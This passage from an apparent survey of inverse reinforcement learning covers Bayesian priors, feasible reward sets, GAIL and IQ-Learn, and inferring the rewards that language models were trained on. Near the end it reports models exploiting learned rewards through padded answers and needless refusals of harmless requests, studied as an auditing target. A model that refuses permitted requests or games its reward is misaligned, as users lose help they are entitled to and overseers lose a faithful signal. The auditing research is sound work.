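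The choice of prior depends on what the designer knows. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between fixed bounds for a designer who knows nothing about the rewards, and a prior with peaks at high and low rewards for tasks with a few goals. Under a Laplace prior, most rewards are likely to be near zero. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's program returns the most probable reward under this prior if the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. But a posterior over rewards often has several peaks, so they prefer its mean to its highest point.

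### Planning with the average

A planner that is unsure of the reward might seem to need a separate plan for each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir showed that it needs only one, the optimal plan for the posterior mean reward. The value of a policy π is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often π collects it, so it is linear in R. The expected loss from using π is therefore

E[V*(R) − V^π(R)] = E[V*(R)] − V^π(E[R]).

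The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy maximises V^π(E[R]). The argument also works when the planner faces new transition probabilities.

Ramachandran and Amir make the stronger claim that the same policy minimises every norm of the losses across starting states, but their proof only covers sums and averages. A designer who cares about the worst starting state can sometimes do better with another policy, because it matters whether the losses in different states occur under the same reward or different ones.

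Calculating the mean exactly is hard, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it from samples:

1. Start from a random reward on a fine grid of possible rewards, and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for it, and update the policy if not. A small change in reward usually needs only a small update.
4. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
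5. Repeat, and average the rewards visited.

For a uniform prior and N states, they prove that the number of steps grows only with N², as long as the largest permitted reward is proportional to 1/N. This limit changes the posterior being sampled, because with β fixed, smaller rewards imply a more erratic demonstrator. They say the limit is no real restriction because the learner can rescale the rewards afterwards, but rescaling the samples does not correct for the changed posterior.

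Ramachandran and Amir compared the method with Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator was still learning the task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method's rewards were substantially closer to the true ones and led to better policies, even though the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution and the learner's prior was uniform. In a second experiment, on simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did better than the uniform and Gaussian priors. Neither experiment changed the environment after learning, so neither tested how well the method would transfer.

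Later work has made sampling cheaper. Calculating Q* from a reward requires planning, but calculating a reward from Q* takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max_b Q*(s', b)].

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore samples values instead of rewards. The simpler calculation also makes gradients available, which lets the sampler take longer and better-aimed steps. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works with continuous states, where it outperformed AVRIL. AVRIL is a variational method, so it picks the best-fitting distribution from a family chosen in advance. Unlike sampling, it cannot reproduce the true posterior if that posterior's shape differs from every member of the family.

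### What more data cannot change

If two rewards give the recorded behaviour the same likelihood, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability where it started:

P(R1|data) / P(R2|data) = P(R1) / P(R2).

The room reward and the log-policy reward both predict exactly 80% in the two rooms. Suppose they are the only candidates and the prior gives the room reward a 40% probability. After a million presses, its probability is still 40%.

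This matters when the buttons swap effects, so that "stay" leads from A to B. An agent in A that plans with the mean of the two rewards should press "stay" if the room reward has a probability above 50%, and "move" if it is below. The prior alone therefore decides which button the agent presses. Better sampling cannot help, because the prior still decides this when the posterior is exact.

### Whether a uniform prior is neutral

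Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that a uniform prior over rewards makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. A designer who chooses this prior because they know nothing about the demonstrator is therefore still making an assumption about how the demonstrator behaves.

In their example, there are two rooms with two buttons each. In the first room, one button keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the second room, where both buttons keep it there. Each of the four room-and-button pairs gets a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and γ is close to 1. Staying in the first room is optimal only if its reward beats both rewards in the second, which happens a third of the time. Of the four deterministic policies, the two that stay in the first room each have a 1/6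 probability of being optimal, and the two that leave each have a 1/3 probability. A neutral prior would presumably give each policy a probability of 1/4.

This may not be a fault. The second room offers two chances of a high reward, so perhaps we should expect more people to go there. Jaynes's difficulty with continuous quantities arises again here, because a distribution that is uniform over rewards is not uniform over policies, and the designer has to decide which should be uniform. Ramachandran and Amir also suggest a uniform prior with no bounds, but this does not solve the problem. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the set of rewards that fit the behaviour is unbounded, so the probabilities cannot sum to 1.

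One proposed prior is even over policies. It bounds the values of the states and the amount that each action loses compared with the best one, rather than the rewards themselves, and treats every reward within those bounds as equally likely. The average of the rewards that fit the behaviour, called the centroid, then has a simple formula. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, every fitting reward is λ log π(a|s) plus the shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s')].

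The prior lets each v(s) take any value between −C and C. For every v in this range, −v is equally likely, so the shaping terms average to zero and only λ log π(a|s) remains. The results for three behavioural models, up to scale and an added constant, are:

| Behavioural model | Average reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s) minus the log-probability of the most common action in s |
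| Exactly optimal, one action per state | 1 if the demonstrator takes a in s, 0 if they take another action, and 1/k if they never visit s, where k is the number of actions |

The first two formulas assume that the demonstrator visits every state. None of the three requires sampling or knowledge of the transition probabilities. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the learner only has to see each state on the demonstrator's path once. If there are 100 such states and each appears in at least 10% of trajectories, about 76 trajectories are enough to recover the average exactly with 95% confidence.

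### When repeating the same actions is wrong

All three averages reward the planner for doing what the demonstrator did. In the Boltzmann-rational case, the demonstrator's most common action in each state earns 0 and every other action earns less. Repeating the most common action in each state is therefore optimal, and Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any new transition probabilities. The same is true for an exactly optimal demonstrator who visits every state.

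When the reward is log π(a|s), the planner can choose an action the demonstrator took less often in order to reach states where the demonstrator was more consistent. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the demonstrator pressed "move" in A 60% of the time and "stay" in B 99% of the time. After the buttons' effects are swapped, the planner presses "stay" in both rooms and alternates between them, because pressing "stay" in B carries almost no penalty (log 0.99 ≈ −0.01).

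Lazzati and Metelli showed the general tendency on a 10 × 10 grid. The demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The planner still favoured the demonstrated actions, much like a policy that matches how often the demonstrator took each action in each state.

Repeating the action is right if the action itself matters. A driver who signals before every turn should keep signalling when the road layout changes. Repeating the action is wrong if the demonstrator chose it for its result, as when a driver turns left because home is on the left. The prior does not distinguish these cases, because it treats v and −v as equally likely. For every reward under which the demonstrator likes room B, it includes one under which they like the button that leads there more than they dislike B. Most people would find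 the second explanation far-fetched.

Fu and colleagues had already found that rewards of this kind transfer badly, which is why AIRL restricts the reward to states. Lazzati and Metelli argue that log π(a|s) minimises the average error when the designer has no further knowledge. But designers usually know something about whether people care about rooms or buttons, and leaving that knowledge out of the prior can reverse the plan. The prior is also even over policies only in the demonstrator's environment, so it can be uneven in the new one.

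### Estimating every reward that fits

The feasible set contains all the rewards consistent with the observed behaviour under a behavioural model. Estimating this set postpones the choice of a reward, so a later user can add constraints, check whether a particular reward fits, or pick a decision rule suited to the task. A learner with unlimited data would know the set exactly, but a real learner has to estimate the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy.

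An error in the estimated transition probabilities shifts each reward in the set by an amount we can calculate. Each fitting reward includes a term −γE[v(s')], so we can pair it with the reward that has the same v under the estimated probabilities. In the two rooms, suppose a learner estimates that "move" in A works 95% of the time when it always works. The reward for that press is then off by 0.5 × 0.05 × |v(B) − v(A)|, or 0.07 when the difference in v is 2.77. The error grows with the difference in v, so no finite sample can guarantee accuracy for every reward unless v is bounded.

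Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recount how the theory developed. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues gave the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the set of rewards that explain the behaviour, for a learner that can try any action in any state. They added a lower bound in 2023. Lindner and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, studied a learner that has to move through the environment to reach the states it samples. Lazzati and colleagues extended the theory to large state spaces where transition probabilities are linear in known features. Further work covers learners that have only a fixed dataset, if the data cover the relevant states well enough. All these results concern how accurately a learner can estimate the set and don't address its size.

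### Choosing for the worst case

One way to act on a feasible set 𝓡 is to choose the decision whose worst possible loss is smallest. If L(r, x) is the loss from decision x when r is the true reward, the choice is

x* = argmin_x max_(r in 𝓡) L(r, x).

Syed and Schapire applied this idea to imitation in 2007 by treating imitation as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the feature weights that make the policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire also assume the designer knows which features are good, so no weight can be negative. This lets the learner outperform the demonstrator. If time in room B is the only feature, the 80% demonstrator who starts in A has a discounted total of 0.8. Abbeel and Ng's learner matches 0.8, which is the only safe choice if the weight could have either sign. If the weight can only be positive, the learner can go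 straight to B, stay there and collect 1.

Transfer is harder because the learner no longer has the demonstrator's performance as a safe target. Take the swapped buttons again, with d = v(B) − v(A) unknown. In either room, the demonstrator's usual button is better than the other by 1.39 − d per press, once shaping is removed from the comparison. Pressing the usual button is therefore right if d is below 1.39 and wrong if it is above. If d can lie anywhere between −D and D, and D is at least 1.39, the worst-case planner presses the usual button with probability 0.5 + 0.69/D. A planner that uses the average reward always presses it:

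| D | Average-case planner: usual button | Its worst loss | Worst-case planner: usual button | Its worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2.77 | 100% | 2.77 | 75% | 2.08 |
| 5.55 | 100% | 8.32 | 63% | 5.20 |
| 27.7 | 100% | 52.7 | 53% | 27.7 |

The worst-case planner limits its largest possible loss but loses more on average. If D is 2.77 and every d in the range is equally likely, its average loss is 1.04, compared with 0.35 for the average-case planner. As D grows, the worst-case planner's policy approaches a coin toss, and its guarantee becomes useless. With no limit on D, every policy has an infinite worst loss, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Lazzati and Metelli usually limit rewards to a fixed range, but nothing in the demonstrations justifies one range over another.

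The average-case planner partly avoids this problem, since it makes the same choice for every D. But that choice still depends on the range being centred on zero. If the designer thought d was probably around 2.77, the planner would press the other button.

Planning with the average also takes less computation. Once the learner has the centroid, it solves one ordinary planning problem, whereas a worst-case planner has to find the most damaging reward for each policy it considers. For transfer, this means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general because the function can have many separate peaks.

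### Measuring how little the feedback settles

The smallest achievable worst-case loss is useful in itself:

I = min_x max_(r in 𝓡) L(r, x).

Lazzati and Metelli call the quantity I the uninformativeness of the feedback for a given task. The remaining ambiguity does little harm when I is small, but when I is large, the task needs more feedback or stronger assumptions.

Skalse and colleagues ask instead whether all the feasible rewards lead to the same decision. This test can be too strict. Suppose only two rewards are feasible, and one gives three actions 1, 0 and 0 while the other gives them 0.99, 1 and 0. The best action differs, so the feedback fails the test, but someone who always takes the first action loses at most 0.01 compared with the best choice.

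Rob-ReL, the algorithm in the same paper, solves the worst-case problem for the task of estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. This is easier than planning because the difference in value is linear in the reward. The algorithm finds the largest and smallest differences, M and m, over all feasible rewards. It returns the midpoint (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is (M − m)/2. Besides demonstrations, it accepts comparisons between trajectories or between policies.

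In their illustration, a simulated person called Alice drives along a three-lane road and values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, and has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The feasible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference is 0.39. Because the feasible range includes zero, the learner cannot tell from this feedback which policy Alice prefers.

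Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires a reward that satisfies every constraint by some margin. No reward can do this if the demonstrator must be exactly optimal, because no policy can do better than the best one. To use the guarantee, a designer therefore has to set constraints that allow some suboptimality, even if the demonstrator is perfect.

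### A safe reward that contradicts the evidence

Sometimes the learner has to return a reward rather than a decision, for instance because someone else will do the planning. The safest reward may then lie outside the feasible set. A host might know that a guest either loves fish and hates meat, or loves meat and hates fish, and finds pasta acceptable in both cases:

| Reward | Fish | Meat | Pasta |
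|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second possibility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Serving fish or meat risks a loss of 1, while serving pasta loses exactly 0.5. To make a planner choose pasta, the host must give it a reward that ranks pasta first, even though pasta is not the best dish under either possible reward. Adding every mixture of the two rewards to the feasible set would not change this, because no mixture makes pasta the only best dish. Lazzati and Metelli give this example in terms of three actions, and say that earlier work had looked for rewards only inside the feasible set.

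If both possibilities are equally likely, averaging the rewards instead gives every dish a mean reward of 0.5, so the planner is indifferent and might serve fish. Only someone who also dislikes risk has a reason to prefer pasta. A reward chosen for safety is therefore a tool for planning and should not be read as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

### Feasible sets without an optimal demonstrator

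Most work on feasible sets assumes that at least one demonstrator is optimal, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops this assumption. For each demonstrator k, the designer specifies an upper bound ε_k on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The demonstrator's feasible set contains every reward under which the shortfall is at most ε_k, and the learner keeps only the rewards that are in all of the demonstrators' sets. Adding a demonstrator therefore either shrinks the set of remaining rewards or leaves it unchanged.

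Several mediocre demonstrators can together reveal behaviour that none of them shows. Suppose each knows a different shortcut. A reward that makes one shortcut a serious mistake violates the bound for the demonstrator who takes it, even if no one else does. A maximum-entropy method that pools the data learns mainly from the majority who don't know that shortcut. The paper proves that such a method's error can stay fixed in cases where the feasible set comes arbitrarily close to the right answer.

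In an experiment on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew about one shortcut. The experimenters measured how far the true optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, and constant rewards stay in the feasible set no matter how many demonstrators there are. Only the comparison with a poor baseline policy rules them out, so the results depend partly on that comparison.

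A second experiment used a test that constant rewards do not pass. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the other four. The experimenters trained a small language model on their responses, then checked whether it scored a fully correct response above one with at most one error. A model that gave every response the same score would get 50%. The feasible-set method averaged 70%, with results rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%.

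The declared bounds replace a probabilistic model of mistakes, but they are also assumptions. If a bound is too small, it can exclude the true reward, and if it is too large, it excludes very little. When nobody knows the right values, the paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

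## Copying behaviour without identifying the reward

Someone who only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment doesn't have to choose among the rewards that fit, because every reward that fits a soft-optimal demonstrator produces the same policy π. The learner can return any of these rewards, or return π without inferring a reward.

A designer can even add a known reward to an unidentified one. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a robot whose policy π is soft-optimal for some unknown reward. A person watches the robot and takes over whenever it does something they dislike. The learner infers only the difference between the person's reward and the robot's from these interventions. It doesn't need to know the robot's own reward. It can use α log π(a|s) in its place, where α is the weight on entropy, because the two differ only by potential shaping.

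In the two rooms, for example, an extra reward of 1 for being in B makes the 80% demonstrator head for B 87% of the time, whether their original reward was the room reward or the log-policy reward. But α has to be correct, because it determines how much weight the old policy gets relative to the new reward.

### Estimating the normalising sum

Maximum entropy methods moved towards pure imitation partly because of a computational problem. Each gradient step needs the feature totals expected under the current reward. Ziebart and colleagues computed these totals from known transition probabilities and a list of states, which are usually unavailable for a robot arm.

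In 2011, Boularias, Kober and Peters proposed relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates these totals from sampled paths. It uses the version of maximum entropy with a reference distribution q, so P(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ). Here q is the distribution of paths under some baseline policy, and Z(θ) = Σ q(ζ) exp(θ·f_ζ). The learner collects N paths with any sampling policy b and corrects for the difference between b and q by importance sampling:

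Z(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i w_i, where w_i = exp(θ·f_ζi) q(ζ_i)/b(ζ_i).

The same weights give the expected feature totals, Σ w_i f_ζi / Σ w_i. Chance events along a path have the same probability under q and b, so they cancel in the ratio, and the learner doesn't need the transition probabilities. But the formula still multiplies the probability of each whole path by exp(reward), so when outcomes are random it has the same flaw as the 2008 model, which treated gamblers as if they could partly choose whether they win.

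The estimate is poor if b rarely takes the paths that contribute most to Z. In the earlier three-path example, the fitted model gives the third path a probability of 62%, and the true Z is 2.87 with a uniform q. If b takes the third path only 1% of the time, about 37% of batches of 100 samples will miss it completely, and those batches will give an estimate of about 1.1.

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, trains the sampling policy b after each change to the reward. The training makes b do better under the new reward, so later samples come from more probable paths. If b matched P exactly, every weight w_i would equal Z, so a single sample would be enough to calculate Z, and the sampling policy would already be a copy of the demonstrator.

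In 2015, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the linear reward with a neural network. The gradient for the reward of a state is the number of times the demonstrator visits it minus the expected number under the model. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, turns these differences into changes to the network's weights.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Boularias and colleagues learned good policies from a few demonstrations in simulated car racing and a ball-in-a-cup game. Wulfmeier and colleagues matched the best existing methods on standard benchmarks and beat them on a benchmark with highly varied rewards. Finn and colleagues trained a robot to put dishes in a rack and pour almonds into a cup. The relative entropy method mostly failed on these tasks.

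### Matching visits instead of rewards

If the reward of every state and action can vary freely, Wulfmeier and colleagues' gradient is zero only when the learner visits each state and action exactly as often as the demonstrator does. Ho and Ermon showed in 2016 that a learner can aim for this match directly.

Let ρ_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, and let ρ_E be the same for the demonstrator. The expected total reward of π is then the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, or ρ_π·r for short. Regularised inverse reinforcement learning picks the reward that maximises

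ρ_E·r − max_π [ρ_π·r + H(π)] − ψ(r),

where H is the causal entropy and ψ is a convex penalty on rewards. The first two terms compare the demonstrator's reward with the most that any policy could achieve, including its entropy bonus. Moving the inner maximum to the front turns it into a minimum:

max_r min_π [(ρ_E − ρ_π)·r − H(π) − ψ(r)].

This expression is concave in r and convex in ρ_π, so the maximum and minimum can change places. The maximum over r now involves only the difference in visits and the penalty, and defines a function called the convex conjugate of ψ:

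ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max_r [(ρ_E − ρ_π)·r − ψ(r)].

What remains is a search over policies alone:

min_π [ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)].

Inferring a reward and then planning with it gives the same policy as matching the demonstrator's visits. The penalty on rewards only determines how the learner measures a mismatch. With no penalty, r can grow without limit wherever the visits differ, so any mismatch counts as infinitely large and the learner must match the visits exactly.

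Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a penalty that turns the mismatch into the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. Kang shows how a classifier can estimate it. The classifier D tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and its best possible answer is

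D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

The learner receives a higher reward for steps that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. In the two rooms, suppose both start in A, γ = 0.5, and the learner begins by pressing buttons at random:

| Room | Button | Demonstrator's visits | Learner's visits | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| A | move | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
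| B | stay | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| B | move | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

These values push the learner towards B. Once the learner's visits match the demonstrator's, D is one half in every row and the learner's reward is constant. Perfect imitation therefore leaves GAIL with a reward that can't be used to identify the demonstrator's reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by building the learner's action probabilities into its classifier.

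Matching visits is stricter than matching Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. Three people in the earlier example had the same discounted time in B, but only the 80% demonstrator ever left it, so visits to "move" in B distinguish that person from the other two. The other two still have identical visits, although one chooses a room once at the start and the other tries to reach B at every step. GAIL returns a policy that depends only on the current state, so it would copy either of them by trying to reach B at every step.

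In Ho and Ermon's simulated control tasks, GAIL, also from an earlier generation of methods, almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. GAIL has to collect new steps from the learner throughout training, so it cannot be used when only a fixed record is available. Kang describes a variant, ValueDice, that works from a fixed record, but cites evidence that its gains over copying the actions directly came entirely from network design and regularisation. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) includes a method that builds the classifier out of a policy, so that training the classifier produces the next policy without a separate reinforcement learning step.

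### Learning Q and reading off a reward

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the adversarial training. Its learner searches over values Q(s, a) instead of rewards. By the soft Bellman equations, any Q determines a state value V_Q and a policy π_Q, as well as the reward for which that policy is soft-optimal:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V_Q(s')].

Leaving aside a penalty on large rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the demonstrator's total reward under r_Q minus the value of the starting state. The future values cancel along each trajectory, as they do in potential shaping, which leaves

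E[Σ_t γ^t r_Q(s_t, a_t)] − E[V_Q(s_0)] = E[Σ_t γ^t log π_Q(a_t|s_t)],

where E averages over the demonstrator's trajectories. The right-hand side is the discounted log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn therefore has the same objective as behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions.

Kang points out that adding any number c(s) to every Q(s, a) in a state leaves this objective unchanged. The addition changes r_Q by the shaping term c(s) − γE[c(s')]. Only the penalty determines which of the resulting rewards is selected, and Kang describes this selection as the penalty's preference rather than identification of the reward.

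In the two-room example, the choice of reward can depend on something as arbitrary as where the demonstrator starts. Suppose the penalty is the average squared reward over the demonstrator's visits, and is too small to affect the fit. If the 80% demonstrator starts in A, the penalty selects the reward with v(B) − v(A) = 0.40. When the buttons swap effects, this reward predicts that the demonstrator will press "move" in A 73% of the time. If the same demonstrator starts in B, the difference is 0.85 and the prediction is 63%. Under the room reward, the correct prediction would be 20%.

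IQ-Learn was a clear advance as an imitation method. Garg and colleagues reported that it often outperformed earlier methods by more than a factor of three on measures including the amount of interaction with the environment it needed.

Kang describes a 2025 method, GLADIUS, that tries to recover a meaningful reward while keeping the simpler training. It also learns Q, but replaces the penalty with an anchor action whose reward the designer knows. Training fits Q to the recorded choices while making it consistent with the known reward. When outcomes are random, judging this consistency from one observed next state adds an error that depends on Q, so a second network corrects for this error by estimating the average next value. Training is guaranteed to converge only under further conditions on both networks.

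*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rewards as computer code. An evolutionary search improves the programs until they explain the demonstrations. The resulting rewards led to strong policies in simulated robotics, a grid world with written instructions, and Android phone tasks. People can inspect such a reward more easily than a neural network, but two readable programs can still fit the same behaviour and assign different rewards in other situations.

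### Rewards implied by language models

A language model is a policy that chooses the next token, a word or part of one, given the text so far. Developers often train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to earn more of that reward without moving too far from a reference model. For a prompt x and response y, the aim is to maximise

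E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures the departure from the reference model π_ref, and β sets its cost. The solution has the same form as relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms gives the reward that the trained model implies:

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the policy does not determine it. It has the same role as v(s), with one free number per prompt.

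Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes that the probability of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the responses' rewards. β log Z(x) cancels in that difference when both responses are to the same prompt, so developers can train π on the comparisons directly, without fitting a separate reward model.

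Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" equally often, the trained model answers "yes" 80% of the time, and β = 0.1. The implied rewards are 0.05 for "yes" and −0.09 for "no", but adding 100 to both would fit the trained model's behaviour equally well. We can therefore use the implied reward to rank answers to the same question, but not to judge whether the model did better on one question than another.

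Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared several ways of copying a trained model from its responses. They used a known reward model to train a version of Llama-2-7B, then tried to reproduce the result from the untrained version. Their own method shows a network one response from the trained model and four from the untrained one, all to the same prompt, and teaches it to score the trained model's response highest. Z(x) cancels here too. They then trained a new model on the learned scores, and GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the original:

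| Method | Score under the true reward | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Supervised imitation | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Learned reward, then reinforcement learning | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Learning a reward worked much better than imitating the responses alone, perhaps because imitation made no use of the untrained model's responses. But DPO, which also contrasted the two sets of responses but without a separate reward, produced the best copy. Beigi and colleagues accept this and want the explicit reward so that they can inspect it.

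### A reward for every token

Even supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give example responses a high probability, implies a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is a special case of IQ-Learn with no discounting and no penalty. The proof uses the cancellation of future values described above. In text generation, each token simply joins the end of the text, so there are no random outcomes, and the fine-tuned model π_SFT satisfies

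log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s).

The log-probability of each token is therefore a reward for it, up to potential shaping. Li and colleagues use shaping to justify ignoring V, then improve the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. Log-probabilities are never positive, so rewarding them directly favours short responses. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the log-probabilities from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning.

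The experiments used four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 100,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o chose the method's responses over those of the fine-tuned model in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three benchmarks. Without the halfway checkpoint, it chose them in 40% to 51%.

It isn't obvious why the reward should help, because the soft-optimal policy for log π_SFT is π_SFT itself. The checkpoint suggests an explanation. If training also penalises departures from π_SFT with weight κ, the best policy is proportional to

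π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/κ),

which exaggerates whatever the second half of fine-tuning changed. If that half raised the probability of one of two answers from 60% to 70%, for example, a penalty with κ = 1 would take it to 78%. The improvement may therefore come from continuing in the direction of training, and not from discovering what the demonstrators wanted.

Li and colleagues also state a theorem that the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The theorem requires a strongly convex penalty, but their equivalence between fine-tuning and IQ-Learn excludes such penalties. Their proof implies that the target reward is the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the demonstrator did. If the penalty is on squared rewards, the target is zero reward everywhere. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust a reward recovered from fine-tuning.

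### Inferring what a model learned to pursue

Other researchers want the reward itself, to check what training has taught a model. They test their methods by training a model on a known reward and seeing how much of that reward they can recover from the model's responses.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language. They then used a maximum margin method to learn a reward for each model that scores non-toxic text above toxic text. The rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Training the original smaller model on its recovered reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, while training it on the true reward cut it to 6.7%.

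Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training and compared eight that classified text about equally well. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. The researchers call this non-identifiability a strength, because the rewards might reflect different human preferences and a developer could pick whichever suits the task. But all the rewards came from one fitting procedure applied to the behaviour of one model, which had learned from one toxicity classifier. The differences between them are therefore better evidence about the fitting procedure than about human preferences.

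When the original training had gone badly, the small model's recovered reward averaged about 406 for one kind of text and 407 for the other. This reward was nearly constant, and its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the ambiguity about the reward as uncertainty to reduce. Its method keeps a probability distribution over rewards that are linear in fixed features of the response, and updates it with five batches of paired responses from the trained and untrained models. The distribution narrowed with each batch. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on the distribution's average reward after the first batch, it avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text. Training on the average rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, without this problem.

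The experiment shows that optimising a badly estimated reward can be dangerous and that more data can help, but not that more data removes non-identifiability. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the response, which rules out the free term for each prompt. Within their linear model, more data narrows the distribution only in directions where the paired responses differ. A reward outside the model could fit the data just as well, and the width of the distribution wouldn't reflect this.

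Uncertainty about the reward also rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This could help an auditor spot prompts where the reward is unreliable. But much of the correlation follows from the linear model, in which features far from the average automatically make the reward more uncertain.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit, but argue that they need only one that explains how training changed the model. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then split the recovered reward into simpler features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to responses known to exploit the reward, such as padded answers or needless refusals. Retraining with a penalty on these features cut the refusal rate for harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model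 still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

This is good evidence that a reward can be useful without being unique. But the search for suspicious features compares examples from different prompts, and the term that depends only on the prompt can take any value. A feature could therefore stand out because of the prompts in the sample rather than the model's responses. The method also needs about 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful for finding problems that nobody has anticipated.

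### Where copying stops being enough

A copied policy repeats the demonstrator's actions even when they no longer have the same effects, which is why the policy GAIL learned failed when Fu and colleagues changed the maze. A reward learned in one environment is no safer, and it did worse than copying in Villin and colleagues' tests.

Language models partly avoid this problem because adding a token to a text has the same effect everywhere. The problem returns when a model talks to people or uses software tools, because the outcome then depends on how they respond. A model trained to run a particular command may keep running it after an update changes what the command does.

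Copying also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. A learner can correct them in the original building without resolving the ambiguity in the reward, because every reward that fits the 80% demonstrator has the same best policy there. If the learner drops the entropy bonus and maximises any of these rewards, it will always head for B. This is an improvement only if the other 20% of presses were mistakes.

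The ambiguity matters most when someone reads a recovered reward as a system's goal. Bou and colleagues hope to help auditors verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve". But the formula β log(π/π_ref) gives a reward for any pair of models that can produce the same responses, regardless of how the models were produced. If a developer fine-tunes a model on French novels, the formula gives a reward for writing like a French novelist, but that reward only describes how the model changed.

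If a model retrained on the recovered reward behaves like the original, that doesn't identify the original model's reward, because retraining on any other reward that explains the behaviour would give a similar result. A stronger test is to use the recovered reward to predict what the original model will do when the same actions have different consequences.

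## When the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

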